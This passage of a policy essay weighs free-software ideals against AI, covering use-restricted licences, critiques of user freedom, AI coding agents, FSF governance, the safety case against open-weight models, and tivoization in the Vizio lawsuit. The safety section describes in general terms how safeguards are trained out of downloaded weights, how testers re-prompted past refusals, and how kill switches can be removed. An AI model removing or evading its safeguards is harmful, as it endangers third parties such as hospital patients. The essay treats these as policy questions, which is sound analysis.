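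There is very little evidence on whether people obey these licences. McDuff and colleagues write that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". A scanner can find a licensed program inside a product, but it can't detect whether someone is using the program to harass an ex-wife. Small developers usually don't know who is running their models. McDuff and colleagues describe no case of anyone enforcing a use restriction, and they say that courts haven't tested such clauses. They built the licence-writing tool and want these licences to succeed, so they had good reason to mention an enforcement success if they knew of one. The Organization for Ethical Source likewise says that no court has tested version 3.0 of its licence. The Corporate Accountability Lab gives developers free legal advice about that licence but doesn't offer to take their cases to court.

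Ordinary copyleft is easier to enforce than a use restriction because the violation is usually in the product. For example, the Software Freedom Conservancy could buy a Vizio television and ask for the source code. Someone who breaks a use restriction may do so on a private computer and leave nothing for the author to find.

Clauses that nobody enforces might still influence people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a defence of Open RAIL as a social institution that could set norms for sharing AI responsibly. According to the Organization for Ethical Source, Mike Nolan was somewhat sceptical when he joined the Hippocratic License's working group, but came to see the licence as "a symbol and tool" for workers making demands of their employers. Mitchell is more suspicious and asks whether AI developers want to fight abuse "or just not feel bad about enabling it".

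Developers seem undecided. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, moved from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and then back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Comparing how people misused those two models would be better evidence of whether use restrictions work than any count of licences, but it would need the tracking tools that McDuff and colleagues say are missing.

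## The social critique: freedom for programmers, not for users

Some critics share the free software movement's distrust of big companies but doubt that the four freedoms have done much for ordinary people. They argue that the movement set out to free all computer users but ended up freeing programmers and the companies that employ them.

### Who got the freedom?

Shreeharsh Kelkar made this argument in October 2026 to AI researchers who hope to build an open alternative to the big laboratories. Kelkar's *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* starts with the first decades of computing, when the main "users" were research labs and other organisations that did their own programming. Manufacturers often gave them the source code. AT&T licensed Unix to university labs for $150 to $800, and the labs changed it to suit their work. The right to change source code was obviously valuable to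 users like these, but most people who bought computers later never wrote a program.

Kelkar says that the world changed around open source, and doesn't accuse anyone of betrayal. Sharing source code is a means to an end, and that end is no longer to liberate users. Kelkar takes this point from the anthropologist Christopher Kelty, who wrote in 2013, "There is no free software." AI researchers who agree on open weights may also want them for quite different purposes, and Kelkar thinks they must decide whom they want to free.

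Kelty's earlier work helps explain why programmers gained most. In *On the Culture of Free Software*, Lovink interviews Kelty about *Two Bits*, his book on the social ideas behind free software. Kelty describes the people who make free software as a "recursive public", a group that maintains and changes the tools and legal rules that let it exist. Programmers who discuss an email program by email can fix whatever annoys them about it. Someone who only sends email depends on this group without belonging to it. The legal scholar Anne Barron, citing Gabriella Coleman's study of hackers, *Coding Freedom*, adds that programmers enjoy the work itself. People who work for pleasure presumably choose problems that interest them, which may not be the ones other people need solved.

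The complaint also comes from inside the movement. Hill (2015), in *Access Without Empowerment*, said that the movement had done much better at giving people access to software than at giving them control over it. Hill (2018), in *Whither Peer Production?*, told the FSF's conference that free software gives freedom to the firms that develop and deploy it but not to end users. Android, for instance, gives phone makers freedoms that many of their customers lack. Hill wanted the movement to direct its campaigns at users instead of companies.

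Stallman could fairly answer that these phone owners don't have the four freedoms, so their situation is a reason to demand them more firmly. Users who have all four and still can't do anything with them are a more serious challenge to his argument.

### A permission and the power to use it

The lawyer Luis Villa lost work when LibreOffice, a free office suite, crashed several times on a flight. A fellow attendee at a LibrePlanet conference insisted that he was still better off with free code. In *Free as in ... ?* (2016), Villa replied that a program that didn't crash would have left him free to finish his slides, and that he couldn't have fixed LibreOffice "without reading C++ comments in German".

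Villa explained the disagreement using the work of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen noticed that India's constitution gave every citizen the same formal rights, but that poverty and caste or sex discrimination kept many people from using them. He and Nussbaum therefore ask what people are actually able to do and be, which they call capabilities. Villa regards the four freedoms as formal rights of this kind, since they forbid others to stop you but don't help you act.

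Suppose a translator who can't program uses a free word processor that crashes whenever she opens one client's documents. A programmer would charge $100 an hour and need seven hours to find and fix the fault.

| What she can do | Cost to her | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Repair it herself | Months or years of study | She has a deadline on Friday |
| Report it and wait | An hour | The developers owe her nothing |
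| Hire a programmer | $700 | It is more than the job pays |
| Share the cost with 34 other users | $20 | She has to find them, and each would rather let the others pay |
| Buy a proprietary word processor | $150 | She can't repair that one at any price |

She will probably buy the proprietary program. A law firm with 350 staff that ran into the same fault would pay the $700 without much thought, because it comes to $2 per person. Both have the same permission, but it is worth far more to the firm. Villa makes this point by comparing companies that run services on free software to the landowners of John Locke's day, who gained most from a rule that the king may not take people's property.

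The permission is still worth something to the translator, because if somebody else pays for the repair, she gets it at no charge. This is the benefit of collective control, and people who never publish anything benefit from a free press in the same way. Villa's comparison treats being able to do a task and having control over the software as the same thing. A reliable proprietary program helps the translator finish the translation, but its owner can still change or withdraw it. Sen's remark about India was a reason to add schools and clinics while keeping the constitutional rights.

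Villa doesn't propose giving up the four freedoms either, but he wants the movement to ask people why they like proprietary software and to count an unusable program as a failure of freedom. He had never heard anyone say that a program was "not free, because it is impossible to use". Freedom 0 doesn't require a program to work. Villa also observed that free software programmers built git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but that it took GitHub, a proprietary service, to make it easy enough for millions of developers to use.

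Villa and Stallman's underlying disagreement is about why freedom matters. Villa calls it a means to the lives people want, so on his view a free program that leaves them helpless has failed. Stallman thinks control over one's own computing matters in itself, and would tell the translator to put up with some inconvenience for it.

### Who does the work, and who profits?

Critics on the left object that Stallman's argument about control leaves out who gets the money. The most developed version of this objection comes from Dmytri Kleiner, who agrees that copyleft has been very effective for software. Kleiner points out that almost every office and factory uses software as a tool to produce something else. Cheaper tools mean higher profits, so these businesses are glad to share the cost of free software. But programmers can rarely live on selling copies of it, so they still have to sell their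 labour, and most of the value they create goes to people who own other things. Copyleft therefore leaves the distribution of wealth roughly unchanged.

Companies pay for kernels because they use them to produce other things, but they seldom pay for games. Kleiner expects little money for free novels and songs either, because people buy them to enjoy rather than to produce something with.

In *Free software production as critical social practice*, Barron (2013) argues that free software is the purest example of a "new spirit of capitalism", even though it looks hostile to private profit. Barron also argues that other industries are adapting the ways of making money that free software developers invented. At the FSF's conference, Hill gave Couchsurfing as an example from outside software. Founded in 2003 as a nonprofit, it let strangers offer each other a bed and banned payment. Its members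 worked out how to trust people they had never met, using personal profiles and references. Airbnb adopted these methods five years later but charged money. By Hill's figures, Airbnb had over 2 million active listings, compared with Couchsurfing's 400,000 hosts.

An essay in the magazine Logic reports the bluntest view, that open source is a way to "dupe people into working for free". This is wrong about Linux, where employees write most of the changes, but it fits many small libraries better. In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test version of Debian took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in xz, a compression library with one unpaid and overworked maintainer. Whoever planted it had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust.

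AI may be adding to maintainers' workload. In *Software Freedom as Civic Care*, audreyt describes the maintainer of curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, answering a formal security report that an automated scanner had produced by mistake. The report took its sender almost no effort, but someone who knew the code had to read it.

Kleiner's remedy, meant mainly for cultural works, is "copyfarleft". Such a licence would let a worker-owned printing cooperative copy and sell a book, but not a publisher that employs wage labour. Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, has proposed a milder licence for software, called Post-Open, whose first draft appeared in March 2024. According to FOSS Force's *Is Bruce Perens’ Post Open License Necessary?*, large companies would pay a fee, while individuals and nonprofits would pay nothing. Perens told Slashdot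 in December 2024 that he didn't want to publish a licence that might let people down in court, so two lawyers were working on the text, without charge.

Both proposals treat some users worse than others, which neither the movement nor the OSI accepts, and Perens's draft states that it isn't open source. A fee would also require somebody to decide how much each of thousands of contributors has earned, roughly as music royalty societies do, and the early drafts hadn't settled how to do this. Post-Open mainly pays developers, although Perens also complains that ordinary people have never heard of open source and that companies even use it to spy on them. Post-Open would help the translator only if some of the money went to fixing faults like hers.

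### Can AI assistants close the gap?

For users who lack programming skill and money, a machine that writes code can perhaps supply the skill cheaply. Stefano Maffulli, who had defended the Open Source Definition for the OSI, calls this the "second liberation". In *AI is the final frontier of Copyleft*, published by All Things Open, Maffulli argues that the GPL gave everyone permission to change a program, but using that permission took years of study or thousands of dollars. Now a person who can't program can tell an AI agent what to change. Maffulli concludes that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, "is more liberating than the GNU GPL".

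Maffulli credits the programmer Armin Ronacher with observing that software is turning from a static monument into a fluid resource that many more people can reshape. Ronacher (2026) makes a narrower point in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, which is that code now takes little effort to write, so re-implementing an existing program does too. The piece doesn't use the monument image. An AI had moved one of Ronacher's own libraries to another programming language by working from its tests. Ronacher is excited by this but writes that we have very little idea how to navigate the new situation.

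Maffulli's main example also involves a programmer. Chardet is a library that guesses which character set a text uses. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that Dan Blanchard, who released the rewritten version, had maintained the library for many years. The case shows that AI saves an expert a great deal of time, but that doesn't establish what Maffulli needs for his argument.

The translator is a better test. She can give an agent the word processor's source code and the document that crashes it, and ask for a repaired copy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that current models can do software tasks of under eight hours, so an agent could make a seven-hour repair, perhaps for a few dollars. She can check that the document now opens, but she can't easily tell whether the agent has created a security hole. She will also have to repeat the repair when the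 next version comes out, unless the developers accept it. Even so, her permission to change the program is directly useful to her for the first time.

The agent also needs that permission. It would have no source code to repair in a proprietary word processor, and the licence would probably forbid the attempt. It could write a small program from scratch, but probably not a replacement for an office suite that opens every client's files. So AI makes free licences more valuable to people who can't program, and Maffulli is wrong to set AI and free licences against each other.

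Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, accepts that AI is lowering the skill needed to change software but objects that this only shifts the user's dependence to whoever controls the AI assistant. If the assistant runs on one company's servers, that company can change the model, withdraw it, refuse certain changes, keep a copy of the user's code, or insert behaviour that the user can't detect. Maffulli partly concedes this in a postscript, where he writes that it would be "a lot better" if the code generators were open source AI.

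The new dependence seems lighter than the old one in one respect. A company that owns a word processor has power over the translator every day she uses it. The assistant's vendor can refuse to make her next repair, but it can't undo earlier ones because the repaired program runs on her own computer. She can also often avoid depending on a single vendor. Mozilla puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the closed ones, and anyone can run them on a powerful enough machine, either their own or one rented from whichever company offers the best terms.

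Hatta's second objection still stands. Even with downloaded weights, nobody can read through a trillion numbers to find out whether someone tampered with the training data. Hatta proposes reproducible training, which would let outsiders check that the published ingredients produce the published model. But none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the training-data information that the OSI's definition requires. The translator can't inspect the mind of a programmer she hires either, but there are millions of programmers and only a few leading models, so one corrupted model could damage many programs at once.

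*Histomat of F/OSS* (2026) concludes from this that free software developers should demand the release of AI models instead of rejecting them. Its author is happy to let AI companies train on his or her code as long as the result doesn't become their exclusive property.

### Who speaks for the movement?

The FSF argues that users should control their software, but it gives neither users nor its own supporters control over the organization. The board appoints its own successors. The voting members are the current directors and some former ones. Associate members pay dues and may comment on directors and candidates, but they cannot elect them.

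The board defended this arrangement in a January 2025 statement, which Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is* quotes. Many people who liked GNU's programs in 1985 didn't share its goals, so a vote of all supporters could have changed the mission. After 1998, open-source supporters could have joined and made the FSF an open-source organisation. Large companies could have paid thousands of people to join. The board now sees a similar risk from people who want licences to forbid harmful uses.

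These are real dangers for an organisation with unpopular principles. But the same protection also keeps out members who share the principles and think the leaders are failing to uphold them. Those members can leave and found another body, much as programmers fork a program, or join an existing one such as FSF Europe. However, only the FSF can write later versions of the GPL, and many programs are licensed under the GPL "or any later version".

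The most bitter dispute has been over Stallman. In September 2019 he wrote to an MIT mailing list about Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI lab who had died in 2016. One of Jeffrey Epstein's victims had testified that she was told to have sex with Minsky. Stallman objected to the word "assault". He thought it most plausible that Epstein was coercing her and that she therefore "presented herself to [Minsky] as entirely willing". Some news reports wrongly said he had called her willing. His critics thought the email played down abuse even when read correctly. They also pointed to accounts of his behaviour towards women and to old posts on his website defending sex between adults and children, a view he withdrew that month. He resigned from MIT and as the FSF's president and director, citing "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations", but remained head of GNU.

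In March 2021 Stallman announced that he was back on the FSF's board. About 3,000 people, and organisations including Mozilla, the GNOME Foundation and the Tor Project, signed an open letter accusing him of misogyny and of prejudice against disabled and transgender people. They called for him to leave all leadership positions and for the entire board to resign. More than 6,000 people signed a letter supporting him, arguing that his critics had misrepresented him and that people shouldn't lose their positions for their opinions.

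The board replied in April that it had missed Stallman's wisdom and that his knowledge of free software was unrivalled, but admitted it had handled his return badly. Stallman apologised for having been "tone-deaf" about Epstein's victims but said he had been right to defend Minsky. Red Hat, a large Linux company, stopped funding the FSF, and a director and several senior staff left.

Stallman has not returned to the presidency. Zoë Kooyman became executive director in 2022. Ian Kelling, a systems administrator who joined the board in 2021 in a new seat for FSF staff, became president in October 2025.

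## The safety case against giving every user control of powerful models

Villa and Hill worry that the four freedoms give users too little control, but some AI developers and safety researchers worry that they would give users too much control over a few very capable models. They argue that if a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, its developer shouldn't let everyone run it in private and change it as they like. A licence that forbids harmful uses wouldn't stop a determined attacker, so the developer has to withhold the weights, at least until the danger is smaller.

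### Why a model might be different

Nobody can recall a model once people have copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. That stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Faults are also harder to fix in a downloaded model, because the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people install it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for everybody at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

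The freedom to change a model includes the freedom to remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away. They can even do it by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. Most users lack the skill to remove safeguards on purpose, but one skilled team can do it and publish the result for everyone else, just as one user of free software can repair a program for thousands of others.

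Finally, the people harmed are often not the users. A patient whose operation is cancelled after a cyberattack never chose the attacker's model, and gains nothing from being free to study it.

This argument applies to very few models, and not to ordinary software such as a chess program. Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, limit their framework to models whose dangerous abilities approach the most advanced in the world. They also leave out the risk that AI systems escape human control, because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

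### What developers hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but didn't offer it to the public. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026), only a consortium of technology companies got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security holes, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare. Willison, an independent programmer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

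Anthropic doesn't ask for a ban on open weights. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he instead wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, measures against copying a model's abilities by training on its answers, and compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if governments hindered open ones. Critics have said so, and Amodei wrote the post partly to answer them.

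OpenAI's position is mixed. In August 2025 it published the weights of two models. Before the release, it fine-tuned them for harmful purposes as a test and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. It restricts its best hacking models to organisations that register. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning in August 2026 about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art.

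Brockman was responding to Z.ai, which had just announced GLM-5.3. The company normally publishes its models' weights, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing this model's weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model's page, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected". After vetted security firms had tested the model, Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

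Three months later, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework. It recommends full release if the risk would be broadly acceptable even if someone modified the model to do harm. If the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons, the developer should suspend the release. The framework also recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't watch for misuse or cut anyone off. It isn't clear that a company would follow this advice if a rival was about to publish an equally capable model.

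### How far behind are the open models?

Withholding a closed model gains time only if no open model can do the same things. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measures the gap between open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. An attack on one of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models.

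| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| UK, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| US, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

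The gap on cyber tasks had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at 4 to 8 months, using other organisations' data.

The abilities these figures measure are changing quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the open models in the table hadn't matched them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind the leading US models. GLM-5.3 then more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploiting flaws. The gap probably widened in the spring and narrowed again in the summer.

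The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But the open models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. Running it through a long simulated attack cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, and this difference matters to both attackers and defenders.

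### How much risk does release add?

A capable open model may be dangerous but add little risk if people could already do the same harm with other models or a search engine. Researchers call the added risk marginal risk. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved.

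Official assessments since then express more concern but still don't call for a general ban. *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. For stronger models, it says developers should test before release what a bad actor could do with the weights. It also warns that small increases in risk compound. If each release raises the risk of a serious attack by 10 per cent over the one before, each increase looks acceptable, but ten releases multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

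Nobody knows how large the added risk is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) acknowledges that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models but adds that this "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That goes slightly too far. Years of release without catastrophe are some evidence about the safety of the models people had then, but much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which is far better at hacking.

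Developers may be able to reduce the risk without restricting anyone by removing dangerous material from the training data, since users can't restore a skill the model never learned. According to the international report, this filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than safeguards added after training. Tse and colleagues caution that the model could still use dangerous information it is given later. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model that can find and repair a fault in a program has most of the skill needed to exploit one.

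### The danger of leaving control with a few firms

If only a few companies hold the most capable models, they and their governments decide what everyone else may do with them. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Washington withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model, in June 2026. Its customers had no copy of their own to use instead. Although AISI is concerned about misuse, it lists as a benefit of open weights that nobody can change or withdraw a model you have already downloaded. Closed models can also be misused. Users have found ways around the safeguards on hosted models, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards entirely.

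In July 2026 more than 50 technology companies signed a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. The signatories included the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes a spokesman for nearly 200 start-ups who called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". These companies have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people need to run the models.

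Open weights also let outsiders check what a developer says about its model. Universities, regulators and campaign groups can test the model for bias or hidden flaws, and some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. The developer of a closed model can offer testers the same access, but it chooses the testers and can refuse.

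Defenders also benefit. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects. The company argued that if the world has open attack surfaces, it "must also have an open shield". A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending anyone a list of its weaknesses.

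Amodei doubts that wider access automatically favours defenders, and he seems right. Z.ai's list averages nine vulnerabilities per project, and somebody has to write, check and install each repair. An attacker may need only one that a hospital hasn't fixed. Defenders do best when they get a capable model first, which is an argument for delaying wider access. But a programme like Glasswing helps only those the company invites, which leaves out most small hospitals and volunteer maintainers.

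Restricting open-weight models in one country would not eliminate them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable ones are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones of its own.

### Who should hold the kill switch?

In 2024 the FSF joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal agency had set up and which also included the leading AI companies. The FSF's main worry about AI safety measures became clear in September 2026.

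On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that gave a panel of experts two months to propose stronger AI safety laws. One idea was to make companies build an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", into their most advanced models. The FSF's campaigns manager, Greg Farough, responded nine days later in a statement that Hall (2026) quotes at length in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches*. Farough accepted the idea of a switch, because control over technology is "a fundamental part of software freedom". But he objected to who would hold it, and rejected "such centralization of power over our computing", especially by the companies that supply the models. He also didn't trust an independent organisation to check that the switch worked. Hall takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to shut it down, but admits that Farough doesn't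 quite say so.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often agrees with the FSF, responded more warmly. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the order as the start of a much-needed dialogue.

Newsom published the recommendations on 19 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. This proposal is close to what Farough feared.

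A switch controlled by the user would protect that user. If an AI agent starts deleting a shopkeeper's accounts, the shopkeeper should be able to stop it without asking anyone. But the switch wouldn't protect others from a user who wants to do harm, because that user won't press it. A switch controlled by the company can stop an attacker who uses the company's servers, but it can't reliably stop a copy of the weights on the attacker's own computer, because the attacker can remove the switch. So California's proposal could work for closed models, with the drawback Farough describes, but would do little about open ones.

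### Whose computing is it?

Farough and Newsom are mostly concerned with different people. Stallman argues for free software because he thinks developers shouldn't have power over users' computing. At FOSDEM (2025), a conference for free software developers, an FSF speaker made the same point about machine learning, saying the whole matter was about "having control over your own computing". The safety argument is about how a user's computing affects other people.

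The GNU Project's distinction between freedom and power fits the safety case well. It counts decisions that mainly affect others as power, so the movement has no reason to defend using a model to attack a hospital as freedom. But a company that decides who may use a model is also exercising power. Which power is worse depends on how much harm each is likely to do, which the movement's definition doesn't cover.

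Stallman does not object to keeping a program private, so a company could keep a dangerous model to itself without breaking his rules. But he rejects the arrangement that most AI companies prefer, in which the public uses the model but only the company controls it. Project Glasswing gives its partners access on similar terms.

Keeping a model secret also carries risks, since a company can use a private model to gain power over people who never use it. Stallman designed his rule for programs such as a private spreadsheet, which affect hardly anyone but their author.

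### Does "ban the act, not the program" still work?

Stallman argues that the law should forbid harmful acts and leave the program alone. For most software this works well. Suppose a million people have a program, one in 100,000 would like to commit a crime with it, and the threat of punishment stops nine out of ten of those. One criminal remains. If the crime is a $5,000 fraud, a court can order repayment. If it is an attack that closes emergency departments across a whole region, punishing the attacker won't bring back the people who died. The law deters equally well in both cases, but its one failure does much more harm in the second.

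Irreversible harm isn't enough by itself to justify restricting a tool, since shops sell kitchen knives even though they can be used to kill. Governments usually restrict a tool, as they do with explosives, when one person could use it to hurt a great many others, would be hard to stop in time, and has few ordinary reasons to own it. The most capable AI models may meet the first two conditions, but they clearly fail the third because millions of people want them for ordinary work. Keeping the weights from everyone would therefore prevent far more legitimate use than keeping explosives from everyone does.

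It is sometimes better to intervene outside the model than to restrict who controls it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which the international report lists among ways to make society more resilient. Screening makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon and doesn't reduce anyone's control over their own computer, so Stallman would presumably not object. Cyberattacks are harder to block this way because the whole attack can happen on computers, often from another country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still use the law after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

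The most persuasive version of the safety case is for delaying release, because a developer can't take a model back once it is out. Delay also does users limited harm as long as open models stay only months behind closed ones, because nobody has to depend on a closed model for long. If governments or companies kept extending the delay, the harm would no longer be limited, and a few firms might become too powerful for anyone to make them release their models.

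Z.ai's two-week wait was long enough to test GLM-5.3, but volunteers surely couldn't repair 2,436 vulnerabilities in that time. Waiting several months would help them more, but a company that does so alone loses users to its rivals.

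## Does a free licence give control on locked devices and remote servers?

Someone can have a copy of a program, its source code and a free licence, and still be unable to change the version that runs on a device or server. A television may accept only the manufacturer's software. Users can't change a program on a company's server, whatever the licence permits. Torvalds thinks it is enough for a licence to make the television's source code public, while Stallman thinks that neither the television's owner nor the server's user is free.

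### How a device blocks changed software

Tivoization takes its name from TiVo, a digital video recorder that ran Linux. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer creates two matching numbers. It keeps one secret (the private key) and builds the other (the public key) into the device.
2. When it finishes a version of the software, the manufacturer calculates a fingerprint of the file, a number that changes if anyone alters a single character. It uses the private key to turn this fingerprint into a signature, which it ships with the software.
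3. Each time the device starts, a small permanent program calculates the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check the signature. If the two match, the software runs.
4. The owner downloads the source code, deletes the part that reports what the household watches, and installs the result. The fingerprint is now different, and the owner can't make a new signature without the private key. The device won't start, or it starts with some functions switched off.

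Stallman calls such devices "tyrants". His definition includes machines that run an owner's software but reserve their full capabilities for the manufacturer's.

Signature checks can also protect a device's owner. *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026) mentions laptop owners who want protection against someone tampering with an unattended machine. An owner who holds the signing key gets that protection and can still change the software, so the dispute is over who holds the key.

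### Why Linux stayed on version 2

The FSF published version 3 of the GPL in June 2007. It requires anyone who sells a household device containing a GPLv3 program to give the buyer whatever is needed to install and run a changed version. The manufacturer can keep its private key secret if, for instance, it lets owners add their own. It may refuse to support changed software, and may cut a device off from a network if the change harms the network. The rule doesn't apply when nobody, including the manufacturer, can replace the software. This exception matches the FSF's lenient view of code fixed inside laptop parts.

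When the FSF published the first draft of GPLv3 in January 2006, Torvalds rejected it because he thought it was insane to make people give up their private signing keys. In his view, the GPL is an exchange of code for code, and TiVo had kept its side by publishing its changes to Linux. Other developers could use those changes on their own machines, and customers who disliked TiVo's hardware could buy something else. Stallman thinks that strangers' ability to run the same code elsewhere doesn't help the owner of a locked recorder.

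Switching Linux to a later version of the licence would also have been difficult in practice. Its licence is version 2 only, without the words "or any later version", and thousands of people hold copyright in parts of it, so a switch would have meant getting their agreement or rewriting their code.

Corbet thinks that if Linux had adopted GPLv3, much of the industry might have moved to another system and stopped paying for Linux's development. He writes that "a kernel that is not used provides no freedom at all". Apple's behaviour makes such a move plausible. The company kept shipping a 2007 version of the GNU command-line program Bash, the last under GPLv2, and in 2019 made a permissively licensed rival the default on its computers. But Linux was much harder to replace than Bash, so some manufacturers would probably have unlocked their devices instead of switching systems.

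Version 2 of the GPL has given some device owners real control. The Software Freedom Conservancy points to OpenWrt, free software that people install on their broadband routers to add features such as ad blocking. They can do this because those routers can run software their owners install. A television with the same kernel under the same licence may not, so under version 2 the owner's control depends on how the manufacturer designs the hardware.

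### The Vizio case

The Conservancy's lawsuit against Vizio has reopened the argument. The Conservancy bought one of the company's televisions in 2018, found GPL programs in it and asked for their source code. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* (2026) counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply it. The Conservancy sued in October 2021 as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone who gains rights from a contract between other people. It argues that Vizio, by accepting the licence from Linux's developers, took on duties to everyone who buys one of its televisions.

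According to the complaint, Vizio makes far more from advertising and viewers' data than from selling televisions. Programmers with the source code could remove the surveillance, or keep old sets working after Vizio stops supporting them. Corbet points out that they can do neither unless the television will run their modified version.

FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal tentatively ruled for the Conservancy that Vizio had to provide the complete source code. On 23 December she ruled for Vizio on a different question, holding that GPLv2 doesn't oblige a company to supply what owners need to reinstall changed software so that the device will "continue to function properly".

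In February 2026 the judge left the main dispute to a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), a law firm's account, describes the Conservancy's two arguments. One is that any buyer may enforce the licence. The other is that Vizio made a separate promise, because a menu on the television offered the source code and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support. The judge found that both arguments depend on disputed facts.

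Baker Botts takes the December ruling to mean that companies needn't permit reinstallation at all. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) reads it much more narrowly. The Conservancy says it never asked for a changed television to keep all its functions, just as someone who replaces Windows with Linux on a laptop doesn't expect Microsoft Word to keep working. It still claims a right to the scripts used to install the software, because GPLv2 includes them in its definition of source code.

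Corbet agrees that the judge didn't decide whether owners may install software with reduced functions, but doubts that she would have decided it differently. The Conservancy's reading also gets little support from the GNU Project, which condemns tivoization but doesn't claim that it violates version 2 of the GPL.

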